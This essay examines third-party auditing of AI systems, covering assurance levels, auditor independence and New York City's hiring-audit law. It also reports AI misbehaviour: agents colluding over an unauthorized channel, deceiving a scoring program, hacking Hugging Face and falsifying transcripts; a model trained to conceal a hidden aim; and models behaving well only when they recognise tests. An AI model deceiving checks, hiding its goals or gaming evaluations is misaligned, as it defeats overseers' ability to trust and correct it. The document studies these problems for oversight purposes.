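Such a certificate is limited evidence about any particular model. Suppose a company's procedure calls for a cybersecurity test before each release, and an auditor confirms that staff ran the test every time and a manager approved the results. The company could probably keep its certificate even if the test was too weak to detect a dangerous model.

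Evaluators of frontier models have started to write their own rules. In December 2025, several of them founded the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard, AEF-1, covers the terms of an assessment. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators who follow it disclose conflicts of interest and cannot accept pay that depends on the result. AEF-1 also covers the limits a developer places on an evaluator's access and on what the evaluator may publish.

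The British government wants to turn this work into a profession. In a September 2025 roadmap, it set out plans for a group of organizations to draft a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need and guidance on the information they should receive. Certification or registration of individual assessors might follow. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The roadmap did not require any developer to hire an assessor.

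### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage and colleagues have published the most detailed proposal for what an outside audit should involve. Brundage works at AVERI, a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and many of the coauthors work for organizations that assess AI systems. They know the practical problems well, but their organizations could gain from more demand for audits.

One paper defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work to verify developers' claims about safety and security and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. Under the paper's definition, a system is frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. Auditors would consider deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction.

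The proposal calls for auditing the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give the wrong impression of the rest. A developer may have a well-protected public chatbot and an internal version with fewer safeguards and more permissions. It may also change the chatbot's filters a week after the audit ends. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and good protection for customer accounts does little to stop a thief from copying the model.

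How confident the auditor can be depends on the AI Assurance Level (AAL) of the audit. The table gives the requirements, rough costs and estimates of readiness for each level, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the auditor still assumes | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through an interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | The company's statements are largely true | Already |
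| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the workings of key systems; some training data and logs; records of decisions and computing use; wider interviews | The areas sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; any process, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
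| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

Brundage and colleagues call the access at AAL-1 black-box, but besides inputs and outputs, the auditor sees the model's written reasoning and the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Even so, the auditor would typically reach a narrow conclusion, for example that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues concede that in some other fields an engagement like this would not qualify as an audit.

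At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use. The main weakness is sampling. Suppose a developer runs 40 AI systems internally and the auditor examines 10 at random. If one of the 40 lacks a required safeguard, there is a 75 percent chance that the auditor will not examine it.

An AAL-3 auditor would also check whether the company had left anything out, for example by comparing its computing capacity with its recorded use. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. If its records account for 205 million, the missing 11 million could run 10,000 chips for about 46 days. Some chips might have been idle, or the company might have trained a model that it did not disclose. The auditor could then ask about the missing hours, but the calculation works only if the company has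 reported all of its chips.

AAL-4 is for situations where the auditor has to assume that the company, or a government behind it, is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audits at this level could one day verify compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and, in the near term, AAL-2 for the most advanced companies.

An auditor with deep access could leak or lose valuable secrets, so the proposal calls for measures such as secure rooms, monitored computers and confidentiality agreements. The developer should not be able to watch the tests or train its models on them. An audit's conclusions should also lapse when the system changes in a way that undermines them.

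Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle for large developers. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost a company at California's threshold 0.2 percent of its revenue. Deciding what counts as passing is harder, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist. Without them, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own policy, but a company with a vague policy will pass more easily than one with a precise policy.

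### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Developers can now negotiate the terms of most assessments privately. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may not get access to the next model, so even an unpaid evaluator has reason to be cautious. Payment makes this worse, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors competing for contracts from the companies they assess may end up approving whatever they see.

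Their proposal says the lead auditor should own no shares in the company, and anyone else on the audit who owns shares should disclose them. It also recommends that people who move between developers and auditors wait before working on related audits. Audit firms should keep auditing separate from consulting and should not depend heavily on one client.

The last rule is hard to apply in such a small industry. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees may threaten the firm's independence. If a firm worked only for the six companies that signed the White House accord and charged them equally, each would supply about 17 percent of its fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could also take clients outside the industry.

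The more thorough solution is for someone other than the audited company to pay. The money could come from insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the whole industry. Insurers are attractive because they lose money when an auditor misses a serious risk, though this works only for risks they are willing to cover. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these arrangements work and did not choose one, but they require such outside funding at AAL-3. They also want an independent body, modeled on the PCAOB, to inspect auditors and withdraw the credentials of bad ones.

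### What developers propose

Developers see a more limited role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" and as a complement to internal work. It describes three uses:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment, for example by repeating its tests or examining whether the results justify its conclusions.
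- Robustness means testing the model with methods that the assessor chooses, including attempts to defeat its safeguards.
- Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or extra staff.

Confirmation and robustness testing can provide assurance. Supplementation generally can't, because it has the outsider do part of the developer's job. For example, if a biology firm designs a developer's test for dangerous knowledge, a different firm should judge whether the test is good enough.

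The Forum reasonably points out that repeating every test is expensive, that models don't give the same answer every time, and that few organizations can do the work well. It therefore suggests concentrating on surprising results and on models close to a danger threshold. Brundage and colleagues also accept that an audit's depth should depend on the risk, but they disagree with the Forum about who decides. In the Forum's report, developers choose when to involve assessors and how deeply, so they can avoid outside assessment when the results would be embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms and auditors who can widen their inquiry when they find something worrying.

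### Auditors inside the company

An internal audit department can in principle see everything, which gives it a large advantage over outsiders. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose such a department for frontier developers in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. It would report directly to the board and could examine models, the systems around them, and governance, such as who can approve a release.

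These subjects differ in how quickly the findings go out of date. Testing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but people soon find new ways to defeat its safeguards, and testing can delay releases. Findings about governance last longer and cost less to obtain. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a department that tested models once a year would fall about three releases behind. They recommend a different schedule for each subject.

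Gomez and colleagues favor using both employees, who reduce the risk of leaks, and outside specialists, who are more independent. A chief audit executive inside the company would bring in the specialists and control what each of them can see.

The EU code's eighth commitment requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages systemic risks adequately. An internal audit department could do that job, but the code does not require one.

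Internal auditors work for the company, so their audits are not third-party AI assurance, and Brundage and colleagues consider such audits too weak on their own to convince outsiders. But internal auditors could make an outside audit cheaper and deeper by keeping organized records and finding problems early. The White House accord calls for both an internal team and an external auditor, which seems better than either alone.

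### The standards lag so far

The table counts from ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, a reasonable starting point for the wide use of large language models. It distinguishes independent assessment from disclosure.

| Date | Rule | Status | Does it require independent assessment? | Years since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | New York City's hiring law | Law | Yes, but only for bias in hiring tools | 0.6 |
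| December 2023 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Only to get a certificate | 1.0 |
| August 2025 | AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Law | No, but signatories of the code agree to it, with exceptions | 2.7 |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Law | No, disclosure only | 3.1 |
| August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers | Law | Only if the Commission decides to evaluate a model | 3.7 |
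| December 31, 2026 | White House accord's deadline for hiring auditors | Voluntary | Yes, but with no legal penalty | 4.1 |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Law, not yet in effect | No, disclosure only | 4.1 |

Under these rules, the standards lag for frontier AI had reached four years by December 2026 and was still growing. One could argue for a shorter figure, since the EU code's outside evaluation requirement came after 2.7 years for companies that signed the code, and the Commission could enforce the underlying law after 3.7 years. New York City's law came even sooner, but legislators wrote it for a different problem.

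ISO/IEC 42006 and AEF-1 set out how assessors should work, but no developer has to hire an assessor who follows them. A law that only required companies to hire an auditor would not change this, because it would not bind the auditor to a standard.

New legislation would take time to close the gap. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would start in about July 2028, more than five and a half years after ChatGPT's release. At one major release every 110 days, developers would bring out about five more models during the 18-month wait.

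## What AI audits have found so far: field studies and experiments

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, through Local Law 144, which covers hiring software. Researchers and state auditors who examined the law in practice found that few employers posted an audit, many of the posted audits had serious gaps, and the city rarely checked them. There is less evidence on frontier models, and it comes mainly from one outside investigation after an incident and from experiments in which researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask other people to find it.

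### Few employers posted an audit

Bias audits under Local Law 144 report an impact ratio for each group of applicants. If a program advances 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.30, or 0.8. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Employers must publish the audit and tell applicants that they use the software. In theory, applicants can then avoid employers with biased tools, which gives employers a reason to choose less biased ones.

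In the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect, Lucas Wright and colleagues tested whether applicants could find this information. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell students searched 391 employers' websites for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew most of the sample from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results provide little evidence about restaurants or warehouses.

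The researchers confirmed 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit, or about 5 percent. Even when employers posted the information, it could be hard to find because they put it in page footers, FAQs or downloadable files.

The compliance rate could be higher than this 5 percent, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of them had to comply. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same program while only one needs an audit. The 14 audits would mean 70 percent compliance if the law covered 20 of the 267 employers, and 14 percent if it covered 100. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for a missing audit that may or may not be a violation.

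The researchers list several innocent explanations for a missing audit. The employer may not use such software, may use it in a way the law doesn't cover, or may still be looking for an auditor. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law.

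Other employers may have done the audit and not published it. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. An employer whose audit had bad results might therefore be better off paying the fine than publishing evidence a plaintiff could use. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of software covered by the law and then declined to post the audit.

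The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but people in the audit industry told the companion study's researchers that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. This doesn't prove that employers generally hid bad results, since those with the fairest software may also have been the most willing to be audited.

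### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits because the city keeps no central collection. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

Much of the difference between this finding and the earlier one of nine low ratios out of 386 comes from what the researchers counted. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had a 2.3 percent chance of being low, independently of the others, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. Low ratios probably cluster in the same reports, and the later study covered another year of audits, so the two figures need not match exactly.

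Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, *s* of whom the software selected, and the audit omits another *x* people. If all of the missing people belonged to that group, its true selection rate would lie between these limits:

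s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

For example, if a program selects 40 of 100 applicants known to be Asian, and the most successful group has a selection rate of 45 percent, the reported impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.45, or 0.89, which looks acceptable. If the audit left out 50 people and all of them were Asian, the true selection rate for Asian applicants could be anywhere from 27 to 60 percent and the ratio anywhere from 0.59 to 1.33.

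On this assumption, 70 percent of the ratios that the researchers could check might really have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing people had the same mix of backgrounds as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28 percent. That is still a lot of uncertainty, given that employers may present the document as proof of fairness.

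The law allows test data when there is too little data from real applicants, and 16 percent of the reports relied on it. In at least one, the auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Scores made this way can't reveal bias in the software, because the software did not produce them. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer may post an audit that contains little or none of its own data.

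The auditors had few rules to follow. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), point out that the city let them decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Even the impact ratio, a simple calculation, was not computed consistently. The law defines it by comparison with the most successful group, so it can never exceed 1, but 54 percent of the audits contained a ratio above 1.

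Most employers lease their hiring software from a vendor, and typically neither the employer nor its auditor can see the training data or the software's inner workings. The audits mostly compare who applied with who passed the screening, which is a form of auditing around the computer. That comparison can reveal a difference between groups, but not what caused it or how to fix it.

One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, even in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Employers may not publish failures, in which case an applicant can learn very little from a published pass.

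### How the city checked

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and has relied mainly on complaints. DCWP's public page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit. But an applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know that software rejected them, let alone whether the employer gave its score enough weight for the law to apply.

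In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the first two years of New York City's AI hiring law and called enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of state auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department that enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. So the small number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying.

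The Comptroller's staff also repeated a review the department had done of 32 companies' published audits. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as audit quality, auditor independence and data. The department had a workbook for these reviews and access to help from the city's technology office, but it used neither.

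This is the most useful evidence on enforcement, because two sets of reviewers looked at the same material. However, the 17 potential violations have not been fully investigated. The 32 companies also came from lists of employers that had published something, so the comparison leaves out those that published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a way of finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting, expect stricter enforcement anyway. That would be good for DCI's business, since it is one of the two firms that audited the most tools in Gerchick's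 collection.

WilmerHale, a law firm with clients on the other side, expects this too. Its *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, says that the department now has more money and staff, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The low counts of 2023 and 2024 may therefore be better evidence about an unenforced law than about compulsory audits in general.

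### An outside inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At least a week passed after the first sign of trouble before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI then asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate how the agents had behaved.

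Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on August 26 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The original plan was for two days at the end of July. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice in August, first so that it could answer their questions about how it had put together the data, and then so that it could give them a fuller set of transcripts (METR, 2026). They had pointed out both problems in earlier versions of the report, so an investigation that ended after two days would have relied on incomplete records.

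The transcripts contained the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. The investigators used them to establish that about 1,200 agents that were each supposed to work alone had used a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring program judged their work. They tried to deceive that program, but rarely seemed concerned about hiding from people. At least one agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it.

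An assessor with only black-box access after the event could not have learned how many agents there were, that they cooperated, or what their motives appeared to be, because this information was in OpenAI's internal records. The findings also matter for prevention, since a company needs different safeguards against agents trying to fool a scoring program than against agents trying to escape notice.

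However, the investigators could not run the model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't do the experiments that would best reveal a cause. For example, the report estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the programs the agents had to attack could not be broken in the intended way. If impossible tasks pushed the agents into cheating, the same model should cheat less on tasks it can solve, but nobody could test this without access to the model.

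The transcripts were also an imperfect audit trail. According to noze, agents had falsified about 7 percent of those the investigators examined. There was far too much material to read. Even without the transcripts, reading the message board at 30 seconds a message would take one person about 580 hours. Three people working ten-hour days for six days have a total of 180 hours.

The investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models do much of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing time paid for by OpenAI. One of these models had played a small part in the incident. Readers on the LessWrong forum drew attention to a footnote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* that described an error in the models' work. One AI analyst had described an agent's conduct without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. Another, asked to review the episode, suggested that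 the first might have made the conduct sound too worrying. The investigators found no sign that either analyst had lied. They caught this error by following it up, but they may have missed others.

OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the company limited it to July 7 to 13, although the report's heading gives a longer period, starting on June 26. A LessWrong reader complained that the agents had been active before and after that week, and that the investigators' fixed list of seven questions did not include whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI's own report covered the whole episode, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but it was not an independent account.

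Another reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could remove text from it and refuse to give the investigators access next time. The investigators wrote that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance is useful, but it covers only what OpenAI showed them. METR did not treat the inquiry as sufficient either, and called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

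### Time and access before a release

Outside assessors usually see less than METR did at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. They describe AAL-1, the lowest of their AI Assurance Levels, as the peak of current practice.

Some details of what assessors received become public when a model is released. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR studied whether the model could cause a catastrophic loss of control. *Progress Report* (2025) explains that METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. This review helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about anything that could have made the results misleading.

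The answers increased METR's confidence, but they came from the company whose model METR was assessing. A financial auditor also asks managers for written statements, but is expected to back them up with other evidence. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of the GPT-5 work before publication, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

Auditors often have little time as well. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing, says that Apollo Research, a British organization that tests models for deception, received one version on January 24, 2026, and another two days later. Anthropic released the model on February 5. In less than two weeks, an assessor can run tests it has already prepared, but has little time to design new ones if the results are puzzling. Apollo's results were puzzling, and it decided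 not to give a formal assessment.

These disclosures are evidence of what particular assessors received, and developers choose what to disclose. They don't show whether another two weeks, or access to the training data, would have changed any conclusion. Researchers can study that question more directly by hiding something in a model.

### Searching for a planted aim

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. Developers often use a program called a reward model to score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained a version of Claude to secretly pursue high scores from reward models, even when that made its answers worse for the user.

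To do this, they invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained Claude on made-up documents that described the flaws. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits. Finally, they trained it to conceal the aim when asked about it.

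Four teams who did not know the aim had up to three days to investigate the model. Three had white-box access and the training data. They examined the model's internal workings, tried prompts designed to expose the aim and searched the data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team had only black-box access, without the training data, and did not find it.

This is good evidence that auditors with enough access can discover a hidden aim, but weaker evidence that black-box access is too little. If access made no difference and exactly one of four equally able teams was going to fail, the team with the least access would still have a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The three successful teams also had access to both the model's internals and the training data, so we can't tell from the result which mattered more.

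The task may have been unusually easy because the training data included documents that described the invented flaws. If a model picked up a bad aim by accident, its training data would probably contain nothing so explicit. All of the teams also knew they were looking for something, and they had no normal model for comparison, so the experiment could not measure false alarms.

When few models have dangerous hidden aims, even a fairly low rate of false alarms can make most alarms wrong. Suppose that 2 of every 100 models have such an aim, and that an auditor detects 80 percent of these but also wrongly reports an aim in 10 percent of normal models. Among 100 models, the auditor would on average raise 1.6 correct alarms and 9.8 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven would be right.

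Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an investigation many times. In July 2025 Anthropic reported in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* that a single agent with a set of investigative tools found the same planted aim in 13 percent of attempts. The success rate rose to 42 percent when another agent combined findings from many parallel investigations. Ten independent attempts at 13 percent would produce at least one correct answer about 75 percent of the time, but someone would still have to recognize it.

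*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, tested many more cases. Its 56 models each have one of 14 planted behaviors, such as a secret political loyalty, that they do not admit to when asked. An AI investigator did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to generate varied prompts. White-box tools helped in some cases, but a tool that worked well by itself did not always help the investigator.

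This complicates the lesson of the 2025 experiment. It may mean that persistent and varied questioning can make up for a lack of access, or that AI investigators aren't yet good at using what they find inside a model. The comparison provides little evidence about what skilled people could do with the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that models trained on documents describing the behavior were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. That supports the suspicion that the made-up documents helped the teams in the first experiment.

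### Models that recognize tests

Black-box tests are also weak because the model may detect them. A test is useful only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Test questions often have unrealistic details that a capable model can detect, such as an implausible company name or an overly convenient chance to misbehave.

Suppose a model behaves badly in 5 percent of the real situations where it has the opportunity, but recognizes 80 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. Assessors will see bad behavior in only 1 percent of their tests. Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be about 1 percent. The assessors also can't easily correct the error, because they don't know how often the model recognized a test.

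The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, stated in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before. The same month, Anthropic disclosed why Apollo had not formally assessed Claude Opus 4.6. In preliminary tests, Apollo saw no flagrant misbehavior, but the model often wrote that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's real inclinations without substantial further experiments.

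The good behavior might have been genuine. A model can recognize a test and still behave as it would have anyway, just as an honest clerk doesn't need to change anything when the auditor arrives. The remarks show only that the tests could no longer distinguish an honest model from one that behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

White-box access offers a partial remedy, because it lets assessors run experiments that are impossible with only black-box access. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the idea of being tested, and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This suggests that recognizing the tests had been improving its behavior, although interfering with a model's internals can have other effects too.

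Assessors can more easily read the model's reasoning, as METR did with GPT-5, but a model may recognize a test without writing that in its reasoning. If the developer is willing to share records of the model's ordinary work, assessors can also study those, since they contain no test to recognize.

### An assurance method tried on two systems

Assessors can also examine how people built and used a system, which doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. The assessor interviews everyone from senior managers to the people the system affects, and collects data, code and documents. They then rate each stage of the work, from deciding whether to use AI to monitoring the finished system.

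Each topic gets separate ratings for the process and for the outcome, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For example, a team might carefully study how a new tool would fit into the office's routine and still produce one that disrupts it. The overall grade also has four levels. The lowest is for systems the assessor did not have enough access to evaluate, so a company can't get a better grade by withholding information.

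Two members of the research team tried the method on a private company's tool for labeling business documents and on a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. The company had already retired its tool, and the agency was still testing its system. They interviewed four people about the company's tool and seven about the agency's system. The researchers also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation on the method and asked what they thought. They report early signs that the method is usable in different organizations and finds problems specific to each system.

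The researchers rightly call this evidence exploratory. They used the document tool to write and revise the method, so only the housing system was a fresh test of it. They also applied the method themselves, and other assessors might give different ratings. The experts judged a presentation without carrying out an assessment themselves, and the researchers found some of them through their own professional contacts.

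Still, Kim and colleagues cite a review in which about two-thirds of existing tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective. Their own method has at least been tried on real systems. The researchers say that finding out whether it improves those systems would require assigning it to some organizations at random and following the results over several years. Such a study should also hear from people the systems affect. The method calls for interviews with them, but neither trial included any affected people, not even the trial of the housing system.

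## Which lessons carry over from computerized accounts to AI systems

Auditors of computerized accounts and assessors of AI systems both need evidence that is inside a machine someone else controls. But the auditors had agreed rules, books that had to balance, and outsiders who could confirm the figures. AI assessors often have none of these. The history of auditing is therefore a better guide to organizing AI assessment than to testing a model.

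### Where the comparison breaks down

Recognized bodies in finance have already published most of the criteria that auditors need, such as rules for when a company may count a sale as income. An AI auditor usually has to develop criteria for each job and then judge whether they are good enough. Claims about AI are also often too vague to check. Shea Brown, who runs the AI audit firm BABL AI, gives the example of a hiring system in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026). An auditor can't check the claim that the system is fair, but can check whether its selection rates for different groups stay within a stated tolerance.

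Bookkeepers also record each transaction twice. A $500 sale on credit adds $500 to sales and $500 to what customers owe, so a program that posts only one half leaves the books out of balance by $500. A thief can get around this check by giving every false entry a match, as Lewis did at Wells Fargo, but it catches many honest errors with almost no extra work. Safety tests have no equivalent check. If a model refuses 970 of 1,000 dangerous requests, no other figure in the developer's records has to agree with the 970.

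A company's bank can confirm its balance to an auditor, and a similar check with the Depository Trust Company could have exposed Madoff. But no outsider already knows whether an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon. Outsiders can confirm only narrower facts, such as how much computing power the developer rented from a cloud company.

AI assessors have one large advantage over accountants, who can't rerun a company's year: they can run a model thousands of times and automate the work. A random sample of 59 entries gives an accountant a 95 percent chance of finding an error that affects 5 percent of the entries in an account. With 3,000 random requests, an AI assessor has the same chance of finding a failure that happens once in every 1,000 requests.

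Assessors need many of those extra runs because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Davis reasoned that one test transaction of each type was enough, since a program treats all transactions of a type alike. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular question 2 percent of the time. A single test would usually miss it, and an assessor would need to ask about 150 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

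### Output tests are enough only for simple systems

Davis accepted audits that compared inputs with outputs when the system was simple and printed its results in detail. Some uses of AI meet those conditions. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) gives the example of software that must reject job applicants who lack a required doctorate. There are only a few levels of education, so an assessor can submit an application with each one and check the results.

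Bias is harder to test this way. An assessor might change "he" to "she" in an application and find no difference, while the model still marks down applicants who mention a women's sports club. The assessor would have to think of every detail that might suggest an applicant's sex.

Random sampling is also weak protection for frontier models, because attackers search for the unusual request that works. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), sampling can't efficiently cover the enormous range of possible inputs, so the results depend on which techniques the evaluator uses. The developer's safety filters can also hide what the model can do, and limits on the number of requests can leave an evaluator with too few results to draw a conclusion.

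However, looking inside a model reveals less than reading a payroll program did. An auditor could find the instruction that rejected hourly rates above $10. A large model contains billions of numbers and no such instruction, and researchers can interpret only part of what they see. In the AuditBench experiments, an AI investigator did best with black-box tools.

Assessors therefore need records besides the model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an intermediate level of access that covers prompts, logs and AI agents' actions, but not the model itself. METR relied on records like these to reconstruct the OpenAI incident. According to the paper, investigators with only black-box access are typically outside regulators or response teams who arrive after an incident.

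A law could give such investigators a right to the logs. It could also require assessors who have seen only outputs to limit their conclusions to outputs. These assessors could report that 3,000 requests produced no dangerous answers, but not that the model is safe.

### Developers have to keep the evidence from the start

In 1984 SAS 48 made auditors plan for files that might be gone by the end of the year. The IRS had dealt with this problem twenty years earlier by making companies keep the records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses the term auditability for the features of an AI system, and of the organization around it, that make an audit possible. Developers have to provide many of these features before anyone uses the system.

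Some of the evidence an audit needs has to be recorded before training is finished. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attack on the training data may leave no visible sign in the finished model, so assessors have to examine the data and the training process. It also suggests comparing a model's abilities with the developer's predictions from before training. A model that is far more capable than predicted is a warning sign, but assessors can only notice it if the developer recorded those predictions.

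Complete records explain less about an AI system than about a set of accounts. An auditor who follows a $500 invoice into the ledger knows why the customer's balance rose by $500. A log of an AI agent's work shows what the agent received and did, but not necessarily why. The agent's written reasoning can help, but it may be incomplete. More records may therefore not make the system much easier for assessors to understand.

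This is a good reason to keep the model as well as the logs. In the OpenAI incident, METR's investigators had no working copy of the main model to experiment on. Lawmakers could require developers to store a working copy of each major model securely for three years, so that investigators could run experiments nobody had thought of when the model came out. At one major release every 110 days, each developer would have about ten models in storage, plus any that it used only internally. The stored copies would be valuable to thieves, so the developer would have to protect them as carefully as the models it was still using.

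### An audit is only as good as the assessor

AI assessors can easily end up like the less expert seniors in Brazel and Agoglia's experiment, who recognized a risk but apparently didn't know what to test. Assessors may need to know about machine learning, law, governance and the industry that uses the system, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The roadmap found no clear route into the work, and assurance firms were training staff themselves because suitable courses were scarce or expensive. Brown adds that people with the best technical skills often have little training in assurance, and vice versa.

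A large industry can still have few people able to assess the most advanced models. The UK government estimated that AI assurance employed 12,500 people in Britain alone, but the specialized organizations that assess frontier AI have only a few hundred.

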